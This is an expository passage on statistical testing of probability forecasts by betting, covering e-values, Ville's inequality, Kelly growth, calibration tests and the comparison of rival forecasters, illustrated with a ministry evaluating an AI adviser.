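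Shafer also warns against using Ville's inequality itself to justify improvised bets, since the theorem starts from a betting strategy chosen in advance. He justifies improvising by a separate principle, that making money against a forecaster without risking more than the initial stake discredits the forecaster. The warning matters little for the proof above, in which Skeptic can choose each stake at the last moment. But that proof requires the forecasts to be right given everything Skeptic knows by then, so a Skeptic with inside information could beat an adviser that had made the best possible use of public sources.

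A tester who keeps betting can lose earlier gains. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulation of 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads about 63% of the time. Forecaster said 50% every time, and Skeptic bet as if the chance were 75%. Skeptic's capital peaked at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ but ended at 2.2. A tester can still count the peak as evidence after reducing it. One of the paper's rules replaces the peak M with 0.1 × M^0.9, which still leaves 1.9 × 10¹³ here. The same rule can wipe out a small gain, and would reduce the peak of 5 in the five-claim example to about 0.4.

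### How to read a capital of 4.6

Skeptic multiplied the money at risk by 4.6 at the adviser's own odds. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive. On that scale, 4.6 is a reason to keep testing the adviser but is far too small to justify dismissing it.

The figure is also a Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. The adviser's probabilities give this sequence of outcomes a chance of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.0038. Skeptic's give it about 0.0173, which is about 4.58 times as much. If the ministry thought the two sets of probabilities equally credible at the start, the probability that the adviser's set is right is now 1/(4.58 + 1), or 18%, by a formula in Vovk (2023), *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*. If it began with odds of nine to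 one in favour of the adviser's set, that probability is now 66%. Both calculations assume that one of the two sets is right, but both may be wrong.

Shafer and colleagues show that one divided by Skeptic's peak capital is a valid p-value, though often larger than it needs to be. Here it is 1/5, or 20%, which is not statistically significant. An exact calculation gives a much smaller p-value. If both players had fixed all five of their probabilities at the outset and the adviser's were right, the chance that Skeptic's capital would reach 5 at any point in the five rounds was only about 2%.

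The two figures differ because Ville's inequality allows for the riskiest strategy, in which Skeptic either reaches the target or loses everything. This Skeptic bet cautiously and would have kept 0.45 even if all five events had happened. But the 2% depends on what both players would have done if earlier outcomes had been different. The record doesn't contain that information, and the weak prequential principle rules out using it. The 20% depends only on the capital Skeptic actually had.

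For a rough conversion from a p-value to a betting score, Shafer prefers the formula 1/√p − 1 because it is easy to remember. It turns a p-value of 5% into a score of 3.5, 1% into 9 and 0.1% into about 31. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, finds this close to an older rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives 3.2 for 5% and 10 for 1%. Converting back to a p-value loses a great deal. In Vovk's example, a p-value of 0.5% becomes a score of 13.1, which converts back to a p-value of 7.6% under the only admissible rule, one divided by the score.

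The two measures can even lead to opposite conclusions. In one of Shafer's examples, a forecaster expects a quantity to be near 0, with a standard deviation of 10, and a rival expects it to be near 37 with the same spread. It turns out to be 16.5. The p-value is just under 5%, so a conventional test rejects the forecaster. Yet someone who bet on the rival's distribution would have lost more than half the stake, because 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37 and was therefore even less likely under the rival's forecast.

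### The most that one claim can show

When a claim fails, it multiplies Skeptic's capital by (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is largest when q is zero, so one failed claim can multiply the capital by at most

1/(1 − p).

If an event to which the adviser gave probability p happens, it can multiply the bettor's capital by at most 1/p, because the expected factor has to be 1 under the adviser's own probabilities.

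| Adviser's probability | Largest factor if the event fails | Largest factor if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.43 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.01 |

The collapse of the ceasefire can therefore multiply Skeptic's capital by at most 3.3 in a bet against the 70% forecast, which is below the level that Shafer thinks merits attention. Even that requires Skeptic to stake everything on a collapse. If the ceasefire had lasted, Skeptic would have had nothing left to bet and the test would have ended, however badly the adviser did afterwards. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on strategies that avoid it. In the five-claim example, the failure of the 95% claim could have multiplied the capital by 20, but Skeptic held some back, so the capital grew only fourfold.

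An ordinary significance test is this kind of all-or-nothing bet. A test at the 5% level specifies in advance a set of results that have a 5% chance if the hypothesis is true, and Shafer describes it as paying $1 for a ticket that returns either $20 or nothing. The same arithmetic limits the evidence from a single claim, since a failed 70% claim shows only that something with a 30% chance has happened.

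The cap on the evidence a single forecast can provide against an adviser rises steeply as the adviser gets more confident. One failed claim of 99% can be strong evidence, and a forecast of 100% has no cap, because a single failure refutes it. If an adviser's forecasts all stay near 50%, each one can provide only a little evidence against it, so the evidence has to build up over many claims.

### Where the idea came from

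Richard von Mises, the frequency theorist, held that a gambler should gain no advantage against a truly random sequence by choosing which throws to bet on. In a 1939 book, Ville replaced this with the stricter condition that the winnings of a gambler who risks only a fixed sum should not grow without limit, even if the gambler can also vary the size and side of each bet.

Ville was interested in infinite sequences and, as Vovk notes, did not treat the gambler's capital as a measure of evidence. In the 1940s the American mathematician Joseph Doob made martingales a standard tool of probability theory and dropped the gambling story. The British statistician George Barnard proposed in 1947 that likelihood ratios could be read directly as evidence while data came in, and researchers studying random sequences gradually began to read martingales the same way.

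Dawid and Vovk brought the idea to forecasting in 1999. In their game, Gambler starts with £1 and plays against Forecaster. They called the sequence of Gambler's capital values a "farthingale". Unlike a martingale, it uses only the probabilities that Forecaster announces along the way, with no overall model behind them. Shafer and Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on such games in books published in 2001 and 2019. In September 2020, Shafer argued before the Royal Statistical Society for betting as a general way to report statistical evidence. The society's journal printed the paper with its discussion as *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021).

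### The result depends on who is betting

Dawid, who opened the discussion, welcomed the proposal but saw a difficulty: a bettor with no particular alternative in mind faces an "embarrassment of riches" of possible bets. Different bets on the same record can give very different results. In the five-claim example, a bolder Skeptic who used q = 0.5 throughout would have finished with 8.3. A Skeptic who thought the adviser too timid, and used 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.98 and 0.8, would have finished with 0.34. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, also asks for real examples in which the goals of the study justify one score over the countless other mathematically possible ones.

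P-values share this limitation. A tester who counted failures in the same five claims would find that the adviser's probabilities gave a 28% chance of two or more failures if the events were unrelated, far above the 2% from the calculation based on capital. Every test has to look for a particular kind of error, and the bettor at least states which kind by choosing q.

The dependence does become a problem if the tester can choose the bettor afterwards. Dawid asked whether someone who placed a family of bets could report the highest score without adjustment. Shafer's reporting rule forbids that, but it lets the tester divide the starting capital among several strategies. Splitting it equally among the three Skeptics here would have produced their average score, 4.4. Ramdas and colleagues confirm that an average of e-values is also an e-value, even when they all use the same data, as long as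 the tester sets the weights without looking at the data.

Other discussants doubted the betting language. The statistician Christian Hennig argued that many people are uncomfortable and unfamiliar with betting, that people often bet irrationally, and that problem gambling makes the metaphor worrying. Participants in the online chat asked for experiments on whether people misread betting scores less often than p-values. That request seems right, since Shafer's case depends heavily on betting scores being easy to communicate.

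Harry Crane of Rutgers University objected that a fictitious bet is useless, because people who make statistical claims should face real consequences for being wrong. Shafer thinks play money is enough, because the bettor is only making a point. Shafer is right about measuring evidence, since the factor by which Skeptic multiplies the starting money is the same whether that money is a cent or a million dollars. But Crane's complaint is about incentives, and a betting score penalizes an adviser for careless forecasts only if somebody acts on it.

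### What low capital means

A final capital of 0.34 shows only that the adviser's probabilities did better than those of a Skeptic who was even more confident. Another Skeptic ended with 4.6 on the same record, so a low capital alone is not a good mark for the adviser.

The coin-tossing simulation gives a more extreme case. The coin was landing heads 63% of the time, so the forecast of 50% and Skeptic's 75% were both wrong. Skeptic's 75% did worse over roughly the first 7,000 tosses, which reduced Skeptic's capital to about 10⁻¹⁵. That loss could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence that the forecast was right.

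A Skeptic who always agrees with the adviser ends with a capital of exactly 1, however bad the forecasts are. An adviser that can anticipate Skeptic's bets may be able to choose forecasts that keep Skeptic's capital low without knowing anything about the events. Shafer therefore describes the test as a check of whether the forecasts are good relative to the tester's knowledge and skill. When the score is low, Shafer recommends trying a rather different bet next time.

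## Choosing the bets and comparing two forecasters

Ville's inequality makes it unlikely that Skeptic gets rich against good forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that Skeptic gets rich against bad ones. A Skeptic who never bets, for example, can't get rich however bad the forecasts are. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies betting tests to inflation forecasts, where the practical challenge is finding bets powerful enough to detect miscalibration.

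### How fast capital can grow

Suppose an event has a true probability r, the adviser gives it p, and Skeptic bets as if it were q. Nobody knows r for a real one-off event, but a tester can assume a value when planning a test, to work out how long it would take to expose an error of a given size. Each bet multiplies Skeptic's capital, so the logarithms of the factors add up. The expected change in log capital from one bet is

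G(q) = r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The slope of G is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below r, zero when q equals r and negative when q is above r. Skeptic's capital therefore grows fastest at q = r, where the rate is

D(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probability and the forecast. It is zero if the forecast is right and positive otherwise. A Skeptic who doesn't know r should bet according to their own belief, because by their own estimate no other bet makes their capital grow faster.

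Maximizing expected capital instead would almost certainly bankrupt the bettor. If the adviser says 0.8 and the true probability is 0.7, the bet with the highest expected return stakes all the capital on the event not happening. It multiplies expected capital by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 each time, or about 58 over ten bets, but the chance of having any money left by then is about six in a million. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), an early version of Shafer's paper on testing by betting, explains this by quoting John L. Kelly, who wrote in 1956 that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets".

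If an adviser says 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7, Skeptic's log capital can grow on average by at most 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028, per forecast. At that rate, it takes about 106 forecasts to turn a capital of 1 into 20, because log capital must rise by ln 20, or about 3.0. The table shows the results if Skeptic bets with a different q.

| Skeptic's q, when p = 0.8 and r = 0.7 | Growth in log capital per forecast | Forecasts needed to reach 20 |
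|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0218 | 138 |
| 0.70 | 0.0282 | 106 |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 133 |
| 0.60 | 0.0066 | 456 |
| 0.50 | −0.0541 | Capital shrinks |

A Skeptic who bets at 0.5 loses money despite being right that the adviser is overconfident. In general, G(q) = D(r‖p) − D(r‖q), so Skeptic's capital grows in the long run only if Skeptic's probability q has a smaller divergence from the true probability r than the adviser's probability p does.

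An adviser that says 0.99 when the truth is 0.9 is much easier to catch. The best growth rate is about 0.144, so Skeptic needs about 21 forecasts. The error is slightly smaller than in the first case, but the claims fail ten times as often as they should. (Capital usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, so the average waits are somewhat longer, at 106 to 121 forecasts in the first case and 21 to 37 in the second.)

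A ministry can also use these rates to judge what to expect from a short record. With 50 claims of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.7, even the best bettor can expect log capital to rise by only about 1.4. This corresponds to a capital of about 4, which Shafer calls the implied target of the bet. Smaller errors take many more forecasts to find. If the true probability is 0.75, Skeptic needs about 406.

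An adviser might also improve during the test. Durand and Wintenberger (2025) studied errors that fade over time in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*. For direct bets like Skeptic's, they construct cases in which the average error shrinks faster than 1/n and the test never rejects. For a cruder test based on Hoeffding's inequality, the limit is 1/√n. After 100 forecasts, 1/n is an average error of 0.01 and 1/√n is 0.1, so the choice of bet can matter a great deal.

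### Betting without knowing the fault

Skeptic usually doesn't know whether the adviser's forecasts are too high or too low. Vovk, Petej and Gammerman (2021), in *Protected probabilistic classification*, deal with this by betting on a family of possible corrections, the simplest of which is

q = p + θp(1 − p),

with θ between −1 and 1. A positive θ treats the forecasts as too low and a negative θ treats them as too high. The bet multiplies capital by 1 + θ(1 − p) if the event happens and by 1 − θp if it doesn't, so θ is the number of tickets Skeptic buys per unit of capital.

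Skeptic can divide the starting capital among several values of θ. In the earlier example, the adviser issued 50 forecasts of 80%, and 34 of the events happened. Skeptic puts 0.20 into each of five accounts.

| θ | Corrected forecast | Account multiplied by | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.64 | 6.2 | 1.23 |
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 6.1 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
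| 1 | 0.96 | Almost 0 | 0.00 |

The total is 2.6. Someone who had known to put everything on θ = −0.75 would have finished with 7.3. Splitting the money five ways always leaves Skeptic with at least a fifth of what the best account would have earned with all of it, however long the record is. The account with θ = −0.5 has to grow a hundredfold to reach 20 by itself. If the true probability is 0.7, that takes about 169 forecasts, compared with 106 for a bettor who knew that probability.

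The family of corrections also has to include one close to the adviser's actual error. Even with θ = −1, the family above corrects 0.99 only to 0.98, so exposing an adviser whose 99% claims come true 90% of the time would take about 50 forecasts instead of 21. Vovk and colleagues prefer a family from the statistician David Cox, part of which raises the odds p/(1 − p) to a power β. Setting β = 0.48 describes an overconfident adviser better, since it changes a forecast of 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.66 but leaves 0.50 the same.

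The best correction may change, for example after the company behind the adviser updates it. To allow for this, Vovk and colleagues take a small share J from every account before each bet and spread it evenly over all the accounts, so that money keeps reaching corrections that have done badly so far but may do well next. They start with all the money on θ = 0, which they call a "presumption of innocence". They run this scheme with several values of J at once and hold half the capital in reserve, so Skeptic always has at least 0.5 left.

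Following a changing fault can sharply reduce Skeptic's capital. With five values of θ and a 1% chance of a change at each step, their guarantee allows each change to reduce it by a factor of about 400. At a growth rate of 0.028, Skeptic would need over 200 forecasts to recover that loss. A bank that makes thousands of sales calls, as in one of their datasets, has enough forecasts to do so, but a ministry with 50 resolved questions is better off with a few fixed corrections.

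A tester can also use the accounts to improve the adviser's forecasts, by averaging the corrected forecasts and weighting each by the money behind it. Because half the capital is never bet, the new forecasts' total logarithmic score is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) worse than the original total.

### Learning the bets from the record

With enough data, Skeptic can estimate the forecasts' fault from past outcomes instead of listing possible faults beforehand. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, did this for weather forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, such as the probabilities of different temperatures tomorrow. They recorded the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Skeptic fits a smooth curve to the distribution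 of past percentiles and bets that the next one will fall where the curve is high.

They tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German weather stations, one, two and three days ahead. The test period ran from 2009 to March 2014, and they used its first year only to learn the shape of the curve. Three stations show what the path of the capital can add to a final score:

- On the island of Helgoland, the day-ahead temperature forecasts were too low, but Skeptic's capital rose mainly in the first half of each year. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated from July to December.
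- At Mannheim, capital rose steadily to about 100,000 against the two-day rain forecasts, because the forecast ranges were too narrow throughout.
- At Schwerin, the wind forecasts looked almost perfectly calibrated over the whole period, and Skeptic's final capital was close to zero. Yet it had passed 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors nearly canceled out.

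By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts were good, the probability of a peak as high as Schwerin's would be at most one in 10 million. Allowing for all 198 combinations of station, weather variable and lead time raises that limit to only about one in 50,000.

Learning from the record works less well when the fault fades. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a similar method that bets using a histogram of past p-values. After a sudden change, the p-values drift back toward an even spread, so the method has a weaker and weaker signal to learn from.

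### Betting on features of the question

An adviser can be right on average but wrong in ways that a tester could predict from the question. The adviser in the earlier example gave a probability of 80% to 25 events about conflicts, of which 15 happened, and to 25 about the economy, of which 24 happened. A Skeptic who ignores the topic and uses the five accounts above finishes with 0.38, while one who splits the money among all 25 pairs of corrections, with one correction in each pair for conflicts and the other for the economy, finishes with about 18.

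Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *Bet on Features*. Their Skeptic sets the size and direction of each bet using a weighted sum of features known before the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights after every outcome. They also prove that if the forecasts are calibrated given what the tester can see, no betting strategy has positive expected growth in log capital, however wrong the forecasts are given information the tester lacks. Such a test remains valid, meaning that it rarely raises false alarms, but it has no power to detect these errors.

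The researchers tried the method on Chronos-2, a popular AI model for forecasting time series, using sales from 1,115 stores of the Rossmann chain. The model forecast quantiles, such as the level that a day's sales should have a 70% chance of staying below. A tester given no features of the day rarely reached a capital of 20 for quantiles near the middle of the range. Testers given a feature, such as whether a promotion was running or whether it was Saturday, reached 20 at far more stores. These results were unlikely to be false alarms, because when the researchers tested perfectly calibrated forecasts for 1,000 simulated sales series, the share of rejections stayed close to the intended 5%.

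A bettor with one good feature sometimes did better than one that used every feature, because it had less to learn. A ministry that tests an adviser on 50 questions should therefore choose two or three features that it already suspects are linked to the adviser's errors, such as the region or the time until the deadline. The feature weights that made money then indicate where the adviser goes wrong, which an overall score cannot do.

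### Using a rival forecast

A natural way to choose the bets is to use a rival forecast of the same event, such as a market price or a forecast from a member of staff or another AI model. Skeptic sets q equal to the rival's probability. The logarithm of Skeptic's final capital is then the adviser's total logarithmic score minus the rival's, so a capital of 20 means the rival's total is better by about 3.

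Comparison also suits the decision a ministry has to make. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) points out that a tester who rejects the only available expert still has to rely on something, probably another untested forecast. A ministry that chooses between two advisers avoids this problem.

But showing that an adviser is worse than its rival is different from showing that it is wrong. If the adviser gives a probability of 0.80, the rival gives 0.60 and the true probability is 0.75, a Skeptic who bets at 0.75 will eventually make a fortune against the adviser, even though the adviser is much closer to the truth than the rival. An adviser can also be calibrated and still lose the comparison, like the forecaster who said 50% every day in the alternating weather.

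Proving that the rival is better requires a different bet. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test the hypothesis that the adviser's forecast is at least as good as the rival's on every question. More exactly, if S is a proper scoring rule for which lower is better, and p_t and q_t are the two forecasts for question t, the hypothesis is

E[S(p_t, y_t) − S(q_t, y_t) | information when the forecasts were issued] ≤ 0 for every t.

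Under the Brier score, the expected difference is (p − r)² − (q − r)², so the hypothesis means the true probability is never closer to the rival's forecast than to the adviser's. If the adviser forecasts 0.8 and the rival forecasts 0.6, the true probability must be at least 0.7 under the hypothesis. Skeptic therefore has to buy and sell tickets at the midpoint, 0.7, instead of the adviser's price of 0.8.

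This makes the test much slower. If the rival is exactly right, Skeptic, betting at 0.6, needs about 29 forecasts to show that the adviser is wrong, but about 133 to show that the rival is better. Betting at the rival's own forecast can also be too bold. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, where the truth lay between the two forecasts, Skeptic did better by betting at a probability between the midpoint and the rival's forecast.

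Henzi and Ziegel applied the test to ten years of rain forecasts for the airports at Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich, made one to five days ahead. They used half the data to set up three forecasting methods and the other half to compare them. One was a general-purpose statistical method. The other two were versions of a method designed for rain, one of which included a measure of how much the underlying weather simulations disagreed.

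For day-ahead forecasts, the bets were against the claim that the simpler rain method was always at least as good as the general-purpose one. Capital ended at about 5 billion in Brussels and 160 billion in Frankfurt, but only 15 in London. For three-day-ahead forecasts in Zurich, capital ended at 32, even though the two methods had the same average Brier score, 0.121, and an ordinary test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.44. These results are compatible because two methods can tie on average when each is better on some days and worse on others.

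A stricter version of the hypothesis requires the adviser to be at least as good as the rival under every proper scoring rule. The true probability then cannot lie on the rival's side of the adviser's forecast, so Skeptic again bets at the adviser's price. Henzi and Ziegel used this version to test whether including the disagreement between simulations improved warnings of heavy rain. With 116 one-day-ahead forecasts, Skeptic's capital reached 3,703 at Brussels airport, but Skeptic lost money at the other three airports.

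### Better on average

A ministry choosing between two unrelated advisers seldom believes that one is better on every question, so disproving that claim tells it little. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test a claim about averages instead. Let d_t be the adviser's expected advantage over the rival on question t, given what was known beforehand. Their hypothesis is

(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t)/t ≤ 0 for every t,

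which means that the adviser has never been ahead on average. They also calculate a confidence sequence, a range for the average advantage that the tester can update after every outcome. With 95% probability, the ranges contain the true average at all times, so the tester can stop whenever one adviser is clearly ahead. The method needs scores with a fixed upper and lower limit, such as the Brier score, but no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

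| Hypothesis under test | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|
| The adviser's probabilities are right | The adviser was wrong on some question |
| The adviser is at least as good as the rival on every question (Henzi and Ziegel) | The rival was better on some question |
| The adviser has never been ahead of the rival on average (Choe and Ramdas) | The adviser was ahead on average at some point |

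Choe and Ramdas compared the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Vegas was better on average, but the 95% range excluded a tie only from about the 10,000th game onward. Both forecasters were good and usually gave similar probabilities, so the difference was small.

The 2019 World Series shows how little a few games can reveal about forecasters' skill. The Washington Nationals won four of the seven games. Vegas had a Brier score of 0.295 and FiveThirtyEight had 0.302 (lower is better), and a Skeptic who bet on the Vegas numbers would have turned 1 unit into 1.09. An invented fan in the paper, who gave the Nationals a 60% to 80% chance in every game, scored 0.274. Forecasting 50% for every game would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

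To compare more than two forecasters, *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) uses the same kind of evidence to maintain a set of the best models. Its examples are forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### Why the likelihood ratio keeps appearing

Skeptic's capital from betting on a rival is a likelihood ratio, the probability that the rival gave to the whole sequence of outcomes divided by the probability that the adviser gave to it. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, show that three conditions lead almost uniquely to this ratio. Their test gives one forecaster, f, a rank between 0 and 1, and the other, g, receives the remainder. They require the test to be:

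- **Anonymous.** Swapping the forecasters' names swaps their ranks.
- **Error-free.** Take any set of outcome sequences on which f's long-run rank is below ε, where ε is less than 1/2. The probability that f gives to that set must be at most ε/(1 − ε) times the probability that g gives to it. For example, f can rank below 1/21 only on outcomes that f considered at most a twentieth as likely as g did.
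- **Reasonable.** Suppose g gives an event a positive probability and f gives it less than ε/(1 − ε) times as much. Then g must also give a positive probability to the event happening and f's rank ending below ε.

The same conditions apply with f and g exchanged. A test that meets all three gives f the rank

P_f/(P_f + P_g),

where P_f and P_g are the probabilities that the forecasters gave to the outcomes so far. In the earlier five-claim example, the adviser's rank against Skeptic is 0.18, the same as its probability of being right when the ministry started from even odds. For any test with different long-run results that is anonymous and reasonable, there are two forecasters for whom it fails to be error-free.

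The rank only shows which forecaster is better, not whether either is right. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the first should rank higher because 60% is closer to the true 50%. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that the test gives a reliable result within a fixed number of questions, provided it counts only those on which the forecasters differ enough.

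The conditions are attractive, but the error-free condition already measures mistakes by the ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities, so it is not very surprising that the result uses the same ratio. The conditions also concern only long-run ranks, so a ministry could still use another score for a short record.

The choice between the likelihood ratio and the Brier score can change which forecaster wins. Suppose an event happens after the adviser gave it a 50% chance and a rival gave it 0.1%. On the following questions, the adviser keeps saying 50% while the rival correctly says 70%. The rival needs about 76 such questions, on average, to catch up under the likelihood ratio, but only about 19 under the Brier score. A ministry that would suffer badly from one confident mistake has good reason to prefer the likelihood ratio.

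## Forecasts that overlap, resolve late or never resolve

The basic betting game assumes that each question resolves before the adviser answers the next one, which seldom happens in policy advice. A ministry may ask for 20 forecasts in one afternoon, several of which depend on the same war, and some may take ten years to resolve. If Skeptic treats these bets as if they came one after another, the test can reject a good adviser.

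### Five claims and one cause

Suppose that on the same day an adviser gives each of five events a 10% chance of happening in the coming year: a strait closes to shipping, oil passes $150 a barrel, a large insurer stops covering tankers, a fuel-importing country defaults, and a central bank makes an emergency rate rise. A naval blockade begins, and all five happen. A Skeptic who staked everything on one of these events at the adviser's odds would multiply the stake by 10. Multiplying the five factors gives 100,000, which looks like overwhelming evidence against the adviser.

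But the adviser may have believed that a blockade would cause all five events and that otherwise none would happen. In that case its probability for all five was 0.1, and the expected value of the product was 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000. That is far above 1, so the product is not an e-value. The z test also fails, because it treats the events as independent. It uses a mean of 0.5 events and a variance of 0.45, so five events give a z of about 6.7, even though the adviser thought there was a 10% chance that all five would happen.

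Averaging the five factors gives 10, and the expected value of the average is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Averaging works however the events are linked, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Skeptic bets 0.20 on each claim at the start and never moves winnings from one claim to another at a price set before the first claim resolved.

A tester who doesn't know how the claims are linked can't do much better than taking the average. *E-values* (2019) shows that, among rules that treat all the claims alike, any valid combination above 1 is no larger than the average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* covers rules that favor some claims over others, and the best of these are all weighted averages, sometimes with part of the money held back.

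Averaging loses a lot of evidence when the claims are unrelated. Five unrelated 10% events all happen together only once in 100,000 times, yet the average return from betting on each is just 10 times the stake, because an average can't exceed its largest member. The tester can recover some of this evidence by asking the adviser for the probability that all five events happen. A winning bet on that combination returns 10 times the stake if the answer is 10%, and 100,000 times if it is one in 100,000. In the second case, the adviser can't explain the result by saying the events were related.

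The tester can also multiply the average factors from successive batches of questions, provided that each batch resolves before the adviser answers the next. If the average factors in three yearly batches are 2, 1.5 and 3, Skeptic ends with 9 times the starting capital.

### Forecasts on a rolling schedule

A central bank that forecasts inflation a year ahead, every month, always has about a dozen forecasts pending. Arnold and colleagues deal with this by giving Skeptic a separate account for each month of the year. The January account bets only on forecasts issued in January, so it knows the result of each bet before it makes the next. Capital multiplies within an account, and the tester averages across accounts. For forecasts h steps ahead, the combined evidence is

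(1/h) Σₖ (product of the factors in account k).

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) describes the same method in tests that compare two forecasters, with one betting account for odd days and another for even days.

The tester loses some freedom to choose when to stop. Ville's inequality still applies to each account, but not directly to their average, because by the time one account settles a bet, the tester may have seen news that bears on bets pending in the others. A tester who uses that news to decide when to stop must let the pending bets finish and count them. Alternatively, the tester can average the highest balance each account has reached and multiply the usual threshold by e ln h, where h is the number of accounts and e is about 2.718. With 12 accounts the factor is about 6.8, so a threshold of 20 becomes about 135.

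*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* applies these methods to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made one to twelve months ahead. Simple methods, such as assuming that inflation will stay the same, were mostly well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate, tended to be overconfident. They failed worst during the global financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests of the whole period alone often missed such episodes.

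A ministry's questions have less regular deadlines, but a tester can sort them into chains in which each question resolves before the adviser answers the next, as long as the outcomes play no part in the sorting. But evidence builds up only along a chain. Fifty two-year forecasts issued over four years form 25 chains of two. If every bet made a 50% profit, the average capital across the chains would grow to only 2.25 times the starting amount, whereas fifty bets made one after another would multiply it by more than 600 million.

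### Selling a bet before the event

Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, avoids pending bets by letting Skeptic trade whenever the forecasts change. ("Diachronic" means "over time".) Each round has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces probabilities for everything still to come, including combinations of events.
2. Skeptic buys or sells tickets at those prices.
3. The next outcome arrives.
4. Forecaster announces new probabilities, and Skeptic closes the old bets at the new prices.

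Skeptic can immediately buy the same tickets back, so holding a bet to the end is also possible. If the forecast for a claim moves from p_t to p_{t+1}, a Skeptic with s tickets gains

s(p_{t+1} − p_t).

The basic game is the special case in which the next price is the outcome, 0 or 1. Every ticket now has a current price, so Skeptic's capital is a single test martingale and Ville's inequality applies at every moment.

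This fixes the problem in the five-claim example. Suppose the claims resolve a month apart, and Skeptic turns 1 unit into 10 by betting on the first. An adviser that believed the claims had a common cause will raise the other four forecasts to nearly 100%, which leaves Skeptic almost nothing more to win. Skeptic ends with about 10 units, which fits an outcome that had a 10% chance. If the adviser instead leaves the other four forecasts at 10%, Skeptic can multiply its capital by ten four more times and reach 100,000. That is fair evidence against the adviser, because it kept offering those odds after seeing the first event happen.

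In the full version, the adviser must give 31 separate probabilities to cover every combination of five yes-or-no events, and about 10¹⁵ for 50 events. Vovk therefore also gives a version in which forecasts extend only K steps ahead. Most advisers, including weather apps, give a separate probability for each event, which is easier to test. Skeptic can still trade on each of those forecasts but can't bet on combinations.

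Vovk also proves a result about acting on forecasts that survive this test. Suppose someone makes N decisions, each costing between 0 and 1 depending on the next K outcomes, and always chooses the option with the lowest expected cost under the forecasts. Their total cost will exceed that of any other series of decisions by less than

2√(KN ln(1/ε)),

unless a particular betting strategy multiplies Skeptic's capital by at least 1/ε. With 10,000 decisions, forecasts one step ahead and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.035 per decision. If each decision depends on the next 100 outcomes, it rises to 0.35, which is a weak guarantee.

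No useful guarantee exists when every decision depends on the same distant event. In Vovk's example, the event has a 40% chance, so the best choice each time is to bet that it won't happen. There is then a 40% chance that every decision is wrong, even though the forecasts were right. A ministry is in this position if its energy, trade and defense plans all depend on whether one war happens.

### Testing a claim through its revisions

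Suppose an adviser gives a 50% chance that a treaty will be ratified by 2035. If it expects to say 60% next month, it should say 60% now. More generally, if p_t is the right probability given the information available at time t, then

E[p_{t+1} | information at time t] = p_t.

An adviser's successive forecasts for a single event should form a martingale, which means that each forecast should equal what the adviser expects the next one to be on average. The last should be 0 or 1, once the outcome is known. If the event resolves in 2035, a tester can check the forecasts for predictable changes long before then.

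Vovk proves that a coherent forecaster who received suitable news could have issued any series of revisions, so no series is strictly contradictory. An adviser that says 50%, 90%, 50%, 90% and 50% may have had four big surprises. But Skeptic can profit from such swings. When the forecast is 90%, a ticket that pays a dollar if ratification fails costs 10 cents, and it is worth 50 cents when the forecast returns to 50%. A Skeptic who had decided in advance to put all the capital into these tickets at 90% and sell them at 50% would have multiplied the starting capital by 25 after two rounds. If the forecasts are right, the chance of multiplying the capital that much is at most 4%. So one claim can produce substantial evidence before it resolves, whereas a 50% forecast that never changes can at most double Skeptic's money.

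Advisers can also revise too slowly. Successive changes then tend to go in the same direction, so Skeptic can profit by buying after a rise and selling after a fall. But if an adviser repeats 50% until the deadline, Skeptic can't profit by betting on revisions, however much news the adviser ignores.

### How often a near-certain forecast should fail

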